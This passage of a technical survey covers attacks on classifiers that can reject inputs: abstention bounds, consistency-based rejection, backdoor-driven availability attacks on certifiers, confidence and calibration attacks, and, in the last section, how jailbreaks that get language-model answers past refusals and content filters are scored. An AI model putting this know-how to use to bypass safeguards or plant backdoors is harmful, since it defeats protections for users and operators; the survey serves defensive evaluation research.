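Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*, study a different attacker, one that can move an image's features (its activations in the network's second-to-last layer) any distance, but only within a random line or subspace. This models networks in which a tiny change to the pixels can move the features a long way.

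A system that must always answer cannot withstand this attack, however far apart the classes are. In feature space, nearly all the data lie close to the centre of a large enough ball. The system divides this ball among its classes, so at least one class has no more than half the volume, and a random point in the ball has at least an even chance of lying outside that class. From an image of that class, a random direction therefore leads to a point outside the class with probability close to 1/2 or more.

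A system that can abstain does much better. Balcan and colleagues give each input the class of its nearest training example if that example lies within a distance τ, and otherwise answer "don't know". To succeed, the attacker's line must pass within τ of a training example from another class, and in a space with many dimensions very few lines do. They bound the robust error on an input by

m · ( kτ / (r · √(1 − n₃/n₂)) )^(n₂ − n₃)

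where m is the number of training examples, r is the distance to the nearest one from another class, n₂ is the number of feature dimensions, n₃ is the dimension of the attacker's subspace, and k is a constant. If the expression in brackets is 1/2, then with 512 dimensions, a one-dimensional attack and 50,000 training examples, the bound is 50,000/2⁵¹¹, which is practically zero. They don't give a value for k, so nobody can calculate the bound for a particular network.

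Lowering τ reduces mistakes but makes the system abstain on more clean inputs. Balcan and colleagues therefore minimize the robust error plus c times the abstention rate on clean inputs. At c = 2, one extra percentage point of abstention is worthwhile if it lowers the robust error by more than two points. (They give c = 1/2 for this exchange, which is the reciprocal of the right value.)

On CIFAR-10, with features trained on labelled images, a linear classifier had a robust error of 100%. The abstaining system, using the same features, had a robust error of 4.8% at τ = 2 and abstained on 3.3% of clean images. At τ = 3, its robust error fell to 2.8%, but it abstained on 10.6% of clean images. Abstention rose because training examples within τ of another class were also deleted, so a larger τ left more gaps in the training data.

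These results don't carry over to attacks with a pixel budget, because a PGD attacker chooses the direction in which the features move, and that direction is far from random.

### A cost that depends on the size of the change

Chen and colleagues propose a measure between free and full-cost rejection. A system should classify a barely altered image correctly, they argue, but rejecting may be the best it can do with a heavily altered one. They set the cost of a rejection with a function ℓ(r) that never increases with r, the size of the change. They use two forms:

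- The step cost is 1 for changes up to α₀ε and 0 for larger ones.
- The ramp cost is (1 − r/ε)^t, which falls from 1 on the clean image to 0 at the edge of the budget.

The loss on an input is 1 if the attacker can make the system give a wrong answer without rejecting. Otherwise, it is the loss assigned to rejecting the smallest change that the system rejects, or 0 if it rejects none. The total robust loss is the average of this loss over all inputs.

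Suppose that in the opening example, 10 of the 25 rejected images had changed by 10% of the budget and 15 by 80%. A ramp cost with t = 2 is 0.81 for each image with a small change and 0.04 for each with a large one, so the total is 15 + 8.1 + 0.6, or 23.7%. A step cost with a cutoff at half the budget gives 25%.

Because different applications have different costs, Chen and colleagues recommend reporting a whole curve. For each α between 0 and 1, s(α) is the share of inputs for which the system does either of two things:

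- it rejects some change of size up to αε;
- it accepts and misclassifies some change of size up to ε.

At α = 0 this is Tramèr's measure, and at α = 1 it is ordinary robust error. A reader can calculate the total robust loss from the curve. With a step cost it is s(α₀), and with a ramp cost it is

t · ∫ s(α) · (1 − α)^(t−1) dα, with α running from 0 to 1

For t = 1, this is the area under the curve.

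The curve can show behaviour that a single figure does not. On MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.4, a network with confidence-calibrated training rejected only 1.82% of clean images, and its robust accuracy was 75.5% when rejections were not penalized. But for 99.3% of the test images, Chen and colleagues found a perturbation of at most 0.02 that made the network reject the image.

That result shows what an attacker could do, but it is weaker evidence about everyday use. One rejected change is enough for an image to fail, even if the system accepts nearly all other changes of that size, so ordinary camera noise might rarely cause a rejection. The harm from rejecting small changes matters most when someone wants the system to reject, as in attacks on the availability of a deployed system.

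### Consistency-based rejection

Chen and colleagues also built a defense for this setting, called consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR). It runs a short PGD attack within a small radius on every input and rejects the input if the predicted class changes. Yu and colleagues' boundary test instead rejected inputs whose class was too hard to change. CPR approximates Laidlaw and Feizi's baseline. Chen and colleagues trained the underlying classifier adversarially so that most clean images would lie far from a decision boundary.

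Their analysis extends the argument about stepping back towards the clean image. Let the rejection radius be δε. An accepted mistake requires the classifier to fail within (1 − δ)ε of the clean image. If the system rejects a change of size up to αε, then a boundary lies within (α + δ)ε. The defense's error s(α) is therefore at most the classifier's ordinary robust error at the larger of these two distances. Setting δ to (1 − α)/2 makes the distances equal, at

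(1 + α)ε/2

The classifier has to be robust only to perturbations up to half the budget if rejections carry no penalty (α = 0), but up to the full budget if every rejection counts as an error (α = 1).

A smaller rejection radius lets the defense accept more small changes. If every clean image lies at least three-quarters of the budget from a boundary, a defense with a radius of a quarter of the budget never accepts a misclassified image within the budget and never rejects an image changed by less than half the budget. Both guarantees assume that the system finds every boundary within the radius. The real defense uses 10 or 20 PGD steps, which can miss a boundary and make each prediction slower.

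### Separate attacks for rejections and mistakes

To measure s(α), an evaluator needs two searches, which Chen and colleagues call the inner and outer attacks. The inner attack looks for a slightly changed image that the system rejects, and the outer attack looks for an image anywhere in the budget that the system accepts and misclassifies. The defense itself runs PGD on x to produce an image T(x), and it accepts x if x and T(x) have the same predicted class.

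They tried three losses for the inner attack. One lowers the network's highest probability on x′, since the defense can easily change an uncertain prediction. Another lowers the highest probability on both x′ and T(x′). The third runs once for every class j and maximizes

log p_j(x′) − log p_j(T(x′))

which looks for an image that belongs to class j until the defense disturbs it.

The main outer attack runs once for every wrong class j and maximizes

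log p_j(x″) + log p_j(T(x″))

An image with a high value tends to have the same wrong class before and after the disturbance. The evaluation also included a version without the second term, and AutoAttack. T has no usable gradient, so the attacks used BPDA for the losses that contain it. Each of the new attacks took 200 steps from five random starts at three step sizes. An image counted as successfully attacked if any attack in the group succeeded on it.

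The outer loss reaches its maximum only when both probabilities are 1, so its optimum is a successful attack. Below the maximum, it can rank a failed attack above a successful one. If the wrong class has probabilities of 0.98 before the disturbance and 0.35 after it, the loss is log 0.343. If both are 0.52, the loss is lower, at log 0.270. The defense accepts the second image but would reject the first if another class had a probability of 0.6 after the disturbance. Within each run, Chen and colleagues kept the candidate with the highest loss, so they may have discarded some successes. Checking the success condition on every candidate could only make CPR's results worse.

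### Results for CPR and earlier defenses

Chen and colleagues compared CPR with five other defenses and wrote inner and outer attacks for each. Two were confidence rules, one on an adversarially trained network and the other on a network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. The others were confidence-calibrated training, the rectified confidence R(x) of Pang and colleagues, and a network with an extra class by Sheikholeslami and colleagues. For R(x), the outer attack maximizes the logarithm of h(x)·p_j(x) for each wrong class j. If this product exceeds 1/2, j must be the predicted class and the product equals R(x). The attack therefore avoids the weighted sums that Pang and colleagues used.

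The table gives the total robust loss with budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. "Free" means that rejections add to the loss only for clean images, "step" means that rejecting an image changed by up to 5% of the budget has a loss of 1, and "ramp" uses t = 2. The thresholds reject about 1% of correctly classified clean images on MNIST and 5% on CIFAR-10.

| Defense | MNIST, free | MNIST, step | MNIST, ramp | CIFAR-10, free | CIFAR-10, step | CIFAR-10, ramp |
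|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, confidence rule | 8.4% | 8.5% | 9.7% | 50.0% | 50.1% | 50.7% |
| TRADES, confidence rule | 6.0% | 6.1% | 7.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.3% |
| Confidence-calibrated training | 16.8% | 92.6% | 94.5% | 72.3% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Extra class | 13.5% | 13.5% | 13.5% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| Rectified confidence R(x) | 8.8% | 8.8% | 10.7% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 51.8% |
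| Adversarial training, CPR | 3.9% | 3.9% | 13.3% | 43.3% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| TRADES, CPR | 4.2% | 4.2% | 13.0% | 42.9% | 42.9% | 43.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the choice among these three costs makes little difference except for confidence-calibrated training, which is designed to lower confidence as soon as an image moves away from the original. On MNIST, CPR does best when rejections have no cost, but it does worse than the confidence rules under the ramp cost because it rejects many images with larger changes that the other networks classify correctly.

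On each dataset, the extra-class network has the same loss under all three costs, which suggests that it almost never rejects altered images. Chen and colleagues trained it with PGD instead of the original method, so this result doesn't test the original method's proven limits on the network's errors.

Counting every rejection as an error changes CPR's figures much more. For the TRADES version on MNIST, robust accuracy falls from 95.8% when no rejection counts as an error to 0.4% when every rejection does. On CIFAR-10, it falls from 57.2% to 45.9%. The strength of the inner attack also matters. On MNIST, lowering the confidence on x′ alone left robust accuracy at 7.6%, while using a loss that promotes disagreement between x′ and T(x′) reduced it to 0.4%.

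Chen and colleagues also tested budgets larger than those used in training. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.4 and free rejections, the confidence rules failed on every image, while CPR with adversarial training failed on 9.6%. CPR's rejection radius was 0.1, so it could accept a mistake at 0.4 only if the classifier failed within 0.3, the classifier's training budget. On CIFAR-10, the radius was only about 1.4/255. At a budget of 16/255, the classifier would have had to withstand changes of about 14.6/255, but its training budget was 8/255. CPR failed on at least 78% of images in that test.

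### From a robust detector to a slow robust classifier

If rejections of altered images are free, detecting attacks may seem much easier than classifying altered images correctly. Tramèr proved that it is at most easier by a factor of two in the budget, if computing time doesn't matter. Given a detector that is robust at distance ε, he constructs a classifier that never rejects and is robust at ε/2. For an input x̂, the classifier works as follows:

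1. Run the detector's system on x̂. If it accepts, output its class.
2. If it rejects, search all points within ε/2 of x̂ for any point that the system accepts, and output the class it gives that point.
3. If there is no such point, output a random class.

To see why this works, suppose the original system is robust on an image x with true class y. The system then accepts x as class y, and it either outputs y or rejects at every point within ε of x. Let x̂ be any point within ε/2 of x.

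If the system accepts x̂, it answers y, because x̂ is within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search must find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts x. The search may find some other accepted point x′ instead. By the triangle inequality,

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ‖x′ − x̂‖ + ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so the system's answer on x′ is also y. The new classifier is therefore right on every x̂ within ε/2 of x. This holds for each image on which the original system is robust, so the classifier's robust error at ε/2 is at most the system's robust error with rejection at ε. Its clean error is no higher than the system's either.

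The construction resembles error correction, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

A construction in the other direction turns a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects x̂ if any point within ε/2 of it has a different class, which is Laidlaw and Feizi's baseline with γ = ε/2. If x̂ is within ε of x and the detector accepts it with a wrong class, the point halfway between them has that wrong class too, so the classifier was not robust on x. Tramèr states this for any distance, but the argument works only if a halfway point exists, and there may be none under L0, for instance when two images differ in three pixels. The detector's clean accuracy also drops to the classifier's robust accuracy.

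### What the proof assumes

The detector-to-classifier proof works for any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, and it extends to systems that use randomness. It does not cover attacks that paste a patch onto an image, because patch size is usually measured by the number of adjacent pixels covered, which is not such a distance. The proof does not conflict with Balcan and colleagues' result that abstaining is essential, because their attacker can move any distance along a random line and so has no distance limit to halve.

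The proof also assumes a perfect search of the ε/2 ball, an optimization problem that nobody knows how to solve reliably for a neural network. The new classifier needs no more training data than the original system, because the construction uses the trained system unchanged and adds computation only when classifying.

### What it implied for published detectors

Tramèr used the proof to check the claims for 14 published detectors on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Where a paper gave no robust error, he calculated an upper limit on it by adding the false positive rate, the share of attacks the detector missed and the classifier's clean error. For one CIFAR-10 detector these were 20%, 19% and 5%, so its claimed robust accuracy was at least 56%. He then compared each claim with the highest robust accuracy he knew of for a classifier at half the budget. The table shows seven of the comparisons,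 including one for a CIFAR-10 detector by Miller and colleagues.

| Detector | Budget ε | Claimed robust accuracy at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, MNIST | L∞, 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |
| Feinman and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Yin and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | L2, 1.7 | at least 90% | 66% |
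| Roth and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Xu and colleagues, ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Yu and colleagues, ImageNet | L∞, 26/255 | at least 7% | 5% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claims implied that one could build a slow classifier more robust than any he knew of. For example, if the figure for Miller and colleagues' detector were right, the detector would yield a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 1.45, while the best known classifier had 30%. None of the papers claimed such an advance in classification.

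Some of these claims partly reflect Tramèr's interpretation. Many of the papers tested only fixed attacks, and he treated their results as estimates of worst-case robustness. A designer who claimed only to detect those attacks would not have made the claim in the table.

### Why this is a plausibility test

The proof produces no altered image that fools a detector, so it can't show that a detector is broken. If the claim made for a detector is implausible, either the detector is weaker than reported or its designers have unknowingly made a large advance in robust classification.

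Tramèr considers the advance unlikely, but his evidence is about current methods. Extra computation might make classifiers more robust, and then a slow classifier with record accuracy would be unsurprising. However, for one artificial problem, researchers have proved that a more robust classifier needs more data regardless of computing power. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images, which suggests that computing power isn't the limit there either. And the slow classifier can use its extra computation only after training. Later attacks by Carlini and Wagner and others broke many of the detectors he reviewed.

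The argument is weaker for defenses with mathematically proven robustness. Unlimited computation helps there, because a slow program could check every point in the budget. Even so, the known results fit the factor of two closely. The extra-class defense of Sheikholeslami and colleagues, in its original form, had proven robust accuracy of 37% at 8/255, while the best proven classifier had 39% at 4/255.

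A claim can pass the test and still be wrong. The noise detector of Roth and colleagues passed because its 66% was below the 79% for a classifier at 4/255, yet an attack that matched the logits of clean images on an ordinary network reduced its detection rate to 0%. CPR's robust accuracy of 57.1% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is also well below 79%, so its claim is plausible, but a stronger attack could still lower the figure.

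The test raises more doubt about a 2025 result from Yun and colleagues, who measured a robust accuracy of at least 93.3% at 8/255 with an adversarially trained classifier. Subtracting the 5% false positive rate leaves at least 88.3%, which would imply that a slow classifier exists with that robust accuracy at 4/255. The best figure in Tramèr's comparison was 79%. Classifiers may have improved since then, but the gap is a reason to repeat the measurement with multi-targeted attacks.

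## Attacks that aim to cause rejections or false confidence (2021–2026)

Tramèr's argument, like most evaluations of rejecting defenses, assumes that an attacker gains nothing from a rejected input. But an attacker who wants to overload human reviewers or shut down a service benefits from rejections. Another attacker may want the system to accept its wrong answers and reject its right ones. Both attackers can succeed without changing any predicted class.

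Take an input x that the system accepts and classifies correctly. A forced rejection succeeds if

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, and A(x′) does not hold

The second goal concerns a whole set of inputs. For every input x_i, the attacker must keep

‖x_i′ − x_i‖ ≤ ε, and f(x_i′) = f(x_i)

Within these limits, the attacker minimizes accepted accuracy, the share of accepted inputs that the system classifies correctly. Coverage is the share of all inputs that the system accepts.

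Suppose a classifier labels eight of ten images correctly, and the system accepts images with a confidence of at least 0.8.

| Images | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 3 correct | 0.95: accept | 0.85: accept |
| 4 correct | 0.95: accept | 0.60: reject |
| 1 correct | 0.70: reject | 0.60: reject |
| 2 wrong | 0.65: reject | 0.90: accept |

Accuracy over all ten images stays at 80%. Accepted accuracy falls from 7/7 to 3/5, or 60%, and coverage falls from 70% to 50%. If these are the attacker's only changes, the robust error with rejection remains 30%, because it already counts the three images that the system rejected before the attack and does not count the four new rejections.

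### Pushing an input over the threshold

To force a rejection, an attacker has to meet only one condition besides the budget. Against a confidence rule, the attack lowers the highest class probability, and against a detector, it raises the detector score. *HALO* (2025), a study of detectors for inputs unlike the training data, separates attacks that get normal inputs rejected from attacks that get unusual inputs accepted. For scores based on the softmax, attacks that get normal inputs rejected move the class probabilities closer to equal.

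With a confidence threshold above 1/2, forcing a rejection is never harder than causing a mistake. Suppose an image within the perturbation budget gets the wrong class. On the straight line between it and the clean image, there is a point where the predicted class changes and two classes tie for the highest probability. Neither can have more than 1/2, so the system rejects the image at that point. The reverse doesn't hold. A defense can allow few accepted mistakes but many forced rejections, as Chen and colleagues found for confidence-calibrated training.

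### Availability attacks on certifiers

A certifier tries to prove that no change to an input within a given radius would alter the predicted class. When the proof fails, the system rejects the input and uses a fallback, such as a simpler model or a person. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) describes attacks that aim to trigger this fallback.

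The attacker plants a backdoor during training and later activates it by adding a trigger to an input, rather than searching for a small perturbation of each input. In the tests, the trigger was a white 4 × 4 patch in the corner of the image. The network must still classify clean images correctly, and the certifier must still certify them, or the owner would notice.

In the indirect attack, the attacker adds a few training images that carry the trigger and have random labels. The network can't learn a consistent class for such images, so its logits lie close together and the proof fails. In the direct attack, the attacker controls training and adds the loss

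max( 0, min_{i≠y} (lower_y − upper_i) )

where lower_y and upper_i are the certifier's limits on the logits of the true class y and another class i. The loss reaches zero once the certifier can no longer rule out some other class.

The table gives results on MNIST. "Provable training" optimizes the certifier's own limits, and the direct attack builds on it.

| Attack | Radius | Clean images certified | Triggered images certified |
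|---|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary training | 0.02 | 87.5% | 88.3% |
| Indirect, ordinary training | 0.02 | 86.6% | 15.6% |
| Indirect, provable training | 0.02 | 97.2% | 33.8% |
| Indirect, provable training | 0.05 | 94.8% | 93.6% |
| Direct | 0.05 | 94.4% | 20.5% |
| Direct, keeping the true class | 0.05 | 94.1% | 0.0% |

The indirect attacks added poisoned images equal to 1% of the training set. The largest drop with this amount of poisoning was about 85 percentage points, in a separate test. The paper's abstract gives a drop of up to 95 points for 1% poisoning, but that figure comes from the direct attack in the last row.

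The fourth row probably reflects a worse result than the failed attack it resembles. With provable training, the poisoned networks classified only 8.8% of triggered images correctly, averaged over five radii, so most of the certified answers at a radius of 0.05 were probably wrong. Certificates don't prevent this because they cover changes to the image that the system receives, which already contains the trigger.

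The direct loss has a similar flaw, since it also reaches zero when the network confidently predicts a wrong class, which the certifier may then certify. This may be why adding a term to preserve the true class lowered the certified share from 20.5% to zero.

Lorenz and colleagues also tried three defenses designed for ordinary backdoors. Two failed to detect the attack. The third, which removes inactive neurons and retrains the network, raised the certified share of triggered images only from 15.6% to 38.0%.

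### Reversing the confidence ranking

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, developed an attack for the second goal, called Attack on Confidence Estimation (ACE). With c(x) as the network's confidence in its predicted class, ACE takes a single step:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇c(x)) if the prediction is correct

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇c(x)) if it is wrong

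If the step changes the predicted class, ACE halves the step size and tries again, up to 15 times. If every attempt fails, it returns the original image.

Galil and El-Yaniv tested ACE on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They averaged the error on accepted images over every possible coverage. In the next table, the black-box attacker could query the target network only for its predicted labels and took gradients from ten other networks. The budget was 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.3/255.

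| Network | Accuracy, before and after | No attack | Black-box | Full knowledge | Random ranking | Worst ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.0% | 7.0% | 43.7% | 55.5% | 24.0% | 58.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.7% | 6.9% | 18.5% | 55.3% | 22.3% | 55.8% |

The last two columns follow from the accuracy. If e is the overall error, a random ranking gives an average of e, and a ranking that puts every wrong answer first gives

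e · (1 + ln(1/e))

With full knowledge of the model, ACE came close to producing the worst possible ranking on both networks. The black-box attack was stronger on ResNet50, probably because the ten substitutes were also ResNet50s.

The paper reports a headline result for EfficientNet-B0 inconsistently. About 20% of the most confident predictions are wrong according to the introduction, but almost all of the most confident 20% are wrong according to a figure caption. Only the caption is compatible with an average error of 55.3%.

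ACE also worked against SelectiveNet, a network with a separate output trained to choose which inputs to accept. On CIFAR-10, at a coverage of 77.8%, attacking the softmax confidence raised the error on accepted images from 0.67% to 8.29%. The network misclassified 6.46% of all images, so accepting every mistake would give an error of 6.46/77.8, or 8.30%, at this coverage. The system was therefore accepting nearly all of its mistakes. Attacking the acceptance output directly raised the error to only 7.72%, even though that output makes the decision.

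An attacker using ACE needs to know which predictions are wrong. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that the attacker could estimate this with another accurate model, or could ignore correctness and favour certain classes. For example, someone trying to bankrupt a lender could raise the model's confidence whenever it predicts that a loan should be approved.

### Attacks on calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it should be right on 80% of the inputs it classifies with a confidence of 0.8. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence.

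Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, studied attacks that raise this error without changing any predicted class. Their underconfidence attack minimizes the gap between the predicted class k and its nearest rival:

p_k(x′) − max_{j≠k} p_j(x′)

As the gap approaches zero, the confidence falls to 1/2 or below, so this loss is consistent for forcing rejections at any threshold above 1/2. It is not consistent at a threshold of 0.4, because the system still accepts an image when two classes each have a probability near 0.5, even though the gap is near zero.

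Their strongest attack, like ACE, lowers confidence on correct predictions and raises it on wrong ones. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it raised a ResNet's calibration error from 0.052 to 0.606, using about 73 queries per image and no gradients. Attacks that only lowered confidence produced an error of 0.540, compared with 0.124 for attacks that only raised it. The second figure is low because the network was right 88% of the time, so even full confidence on every image would give an error of only about 0.12.

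Existing detectors were also worse at detecting these attacks than ordinary ones. The AUC of one detector fell from 0.90 on ordinary attacks to 0.54 on underconfidence attacks and 0.64 on overconfidence attacks. If the system rejects whatever the detector flags, an attacker who wants a rejection also succeeds when the attack is detected.

Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, raised a ResNet50's calibration error on ImageNet from 3.7% to 47.2% with a budget of 2/255. On an adversarially trained version, the strongest of their four attacks at that budget raised it only from 9.0% to 13.5%. Galil and El-Yaniv, however, found that adversarial training gave no significant protection against ACE. The two results may be compatible, because calibration and ranking are different properties. An attack could reverse the ranking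 with very small changes to the scores, for example by leaving every correct prediction at a confidence of 0.80 and every wrong one at 0.81.

Obadinma and colleagues propose a defense that moves low confidence scores into a higher, narrower range. If such a rescaling preserves the order of the scores, it accepts the same images at a given coverage, so it can repair calibration without changing accuracy on the accepted images.

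Researchers have since extended these attacks to other kinds of output. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes an attack on systems that return a set of possible classes. The attack enlarges the set, making it less informative. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) covers attacks on the confidence that language models state in words. For networks that classify the nodes of a graph, *The Confidence Trap* (2026) notes that even minimal gradient-based changes often alter the predicted class, so a calibration attack needs a different search method.

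### Vision-language models with a fixed answer

A vision-language model answers questions about images in free text. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) altered only the image, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, and required the answer to stay exactly the same. During the search, the logit of each answer token had to exceed that of its closest rival by a fixed margin. They then generated the answer again from the saved image and discarded the image if the answer had changed.

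The experiments covered four models, three sets of questions and seven ways of measuring confidence. Before the attack, the median AUC for ranking correct answers above wrong ones was between 0.72 and 0.83. Afterwards it was at most 0.09, and the ranking was worse than chance in 83 of the 84 combinations.

In those results, the attacker knows which answers are correct. An attacker who doesn't know this can instead lower high confidence and raise low confidence. This reduced the AUC to between 0.26 and 0.46 for the two measures that Khanmohammadi and colleagues could test fairly. The ranking was still worse than chance, but much better than under the first attack.

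In one test, a threshold accepted 10% of wrong answers on clean images. Under attack, the system accepted up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. For one model, accuracy on accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2%. Half of the answers in that test set were correct, so accepting every answer would have given 50%. Checking answers with a separate model helped only until the attacker could query that model or use its gradients.

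### What a rejection costs

The harm from a forced rejection depends on the fallback. Lorenz and colleagues write the average cost per input as

c_total = c_model + a · c_fallback

where a is the share of inputs that the system rejects. They estimate that a person takes about 1,000 times as long as a model to classify an input.

Suppose a service handles 1,000 inputs an hour, rejects 2% of clean ones, and needs 30 seconds to review each rejection. Reviewers spend 10 minutes per hour on these reviews. If an attacker supplies 100 of the 1,000 inputs and gets 95 of them rejected, the number of reviews per hour rises from 20 to 113, and they take more than 56 minutes. A service with one part-time reviewer would fall behind, and legitimate users would have to wait.

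Lorenz and colleagues describe a similar case in which an attacker hides a trigger in a software library, so that an app store has to review many apps by hand. Emde and colleagues note that operators may withdraw a model when its monitored calibration looks abnormal, so an attacker could cause a denial of service without causing any rejections.

The system's owner may also want rejections. In *Confidential Guardian*, Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) consider a lender that trains its model to be uncertain about a chosen group, then sends those applicants through a discouraging review. The model still predicts the right class for them, so an accuracy check does not reveal the problem. With ten classes, it could give the right class a probability of 0.235 and every other class 0.085. Rabanser and colleagues propose that an auditor measure calibration on reference data that includes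 the affected group, since a model that is nearly always right at a confidence of 0.235 is miscalibrated.

### When rejection is still the better outcome

In some uses, such as Laidlaw and Feizi's medical example, a needless rejection does far less harm than a wrong answer. *Towards Reliable Time Series Forecasting under Future Uncertainty* (2025) attributes to Chow the classical rule for a fixed rejection cost c, which is to reject when the highest probability is below 1 − c. If c is 0.1, an attacker must force ten rejections to do as much damage as one accepted mistake, but c stays at 0.1 only while reviewers can keep up with the rejected inputs.

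*When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) gives a more general result in favor of the option to reject: in a simple model with one input feature and a threshold, being able to abstain never leaves the decision maker worse off, however large the penalty for abstaining. This assumes the decision maker chooses optimally when to abstain and anticipates how the other side will respond. A threshold set only on clean data does not meet that condition.

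Attacks on the ranking weaken the case for rejection further. If an attack changes no predicted class, a system with a rejection option can't give more wrong answers than the same system without one. In the opening example, the system with rejection still gives two wrong answers but only three right answers instead of eight, so the rejections do harm without preventing any mistakes.

### What a defense should report

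An evaluation that covers these attackers needs at least three figures beyond the robust error with rejection:

- the share of correctly classified, accepted inputs for which an attack within the budget can force a rejection;
- accepted accuracy and coverage under an attack that leaves every class unchanged, using the threshold set on clean data;
- the rejection rate that the fallback can handle before it slows down or fails.

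The second figure should be measured against attackers who know the true classes and attackers who don't. Robust accuracy can't replace it. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) warns that robust accuracy can improve while the ranking of uncertain inputs gets worse, and instead aims to minimize the error on accepted inputs at a chosen coverage under attack.

These measurements show only what particular attacks achieved. Lorenz and colleagues call for guaranteed limits on how often an attacker can force a system to abstain. Emde and colleagues' method is a starting point for small perturbations, but not for backdoors. It uses a proof that no perturbation within the budget can change an input's predicted class, along with lower and upper limits on the prediction's confidence. To find the worst calibration, they then bound a related score by assigning each correct prediction its lower limit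 and each wrong one its upper limit.

The same limits bound accepted accuracy. Suppose 80 of 100 predictions are correct and the threshold is 0.8. If 50 of the correct predictions have lower limits of at least 0.8, the attacker can't force the system to reject those 50. If only 8 of the wrong predictions have upper limits of at least 0.8, the system can accept at most 8 mistakes. Accepted accuracy can't fall below 50/58, or about 86%, under any attack within the budget.

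## Language models that refuse or filter (2023–2026)

A chatbot built on a language model can also decline to answer. Its developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and often adds filters, which are separate classifiers that block a request before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user. A jailbreak is an attack that gets a harmful answer past these safeguards. The attacker can usually write any text, so the attack has no perturbation budget.

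Attack success is harder to measure for a language model than for an image classifier, because someone has to judge whether a free-text answer does the harmful task, rather than just compare a predicted class with the true one. The measured success rate therefore depends on the judge as well as on the attack and the defense.

### Success against the whole system

Write G for the harmful task, P for the attacker's prompt and R for the model's answer. With a filter on each side of the model, the success condition is

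the input filter accepts P, and the output filter accepts R, and R does G well

A refusal by the model fails the last part because it doesn't do the task. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) states almost the same condition, but its judge decides only whether the answer is harmful and serves the goal, not how well it serves that goal.

Many published scores test only one part. The table shows how two of them would count some typical outcomes.

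| Outcome | No refusal phrase in R | Filters accept | Full condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model apologizes and refuses, filters accept | failure | success | failure |
| Model gives a vague, useless answer, filters accept | success | success | failure |
| Model gives a useful harmful answer, output filter blocks it | success | failure | failure |
| Model gives a useful harmful answer, filters accept | success | success | success |

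Xin and colleagues report their main results as a pass rate, the share of harmful prompts that get through both filter stages. This rate does not include the judge's verdict. For one attack on Qwen2.5-7B, 27% of attempts passed OpenAI's moderation filter, although the judge found no harmful answers.

Measuring separately how often an attack produces harmful answers and how often it passes the filter only sets limits on how often it does both. One attack on Mistral-7B produced harmful answers 98% of the time and passed the same filter 37% of the time, so between 35% and 37% of attempts did both. For another attack the rates were 67% and 29%, so the share that did both could be anywhere from 0% to 29%. To get the actual figure, an evaluator has to check both conditions on each attempt.

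### Searching for refusal phrases

Early studies used a much simpler test. They counted an attack as successful if the response did not begin with a phrase from a fixed list of refusals (Mu, 2026, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*). *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) cites four evaluation protocols that treated any output as unsafe if it lacked strings such as "I'm sorry".

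This test is easy to run and reproduce, but it counts nonsense and evasive answers as successes. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a published attack with a claimed 43% success rate against GPT-4 and found that the outputs were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

Phrase searches can also mistake an answer for a refusal, since a model may apologize and then answer anyway. They are still used for other purposes. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) describes using one to find refusals in answers to medical and trivia questions. The phrases searched for include "as an ai" and "i do not have", which could easily appear in an ordinary answer.

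### StrongREJECT

Souly and colleagues built a test set of 313 forbidden requests and an automated judge that scores how useful each answer would be to the attacker. They chose requests that current models refused, and whose answers a person with internet access could research within an hour, so that evaluators could check them. The judge is a language model with a written rubric. It decides whether the response is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

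(1 − refused) · (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal always scores 0, however detailed it is. The other two ratings can offset each other, so an answer that is fully specific but not at all convincing scores 0.5. Using the smaller rating would give 0, which is closer to a requirement that the answer do the task well.

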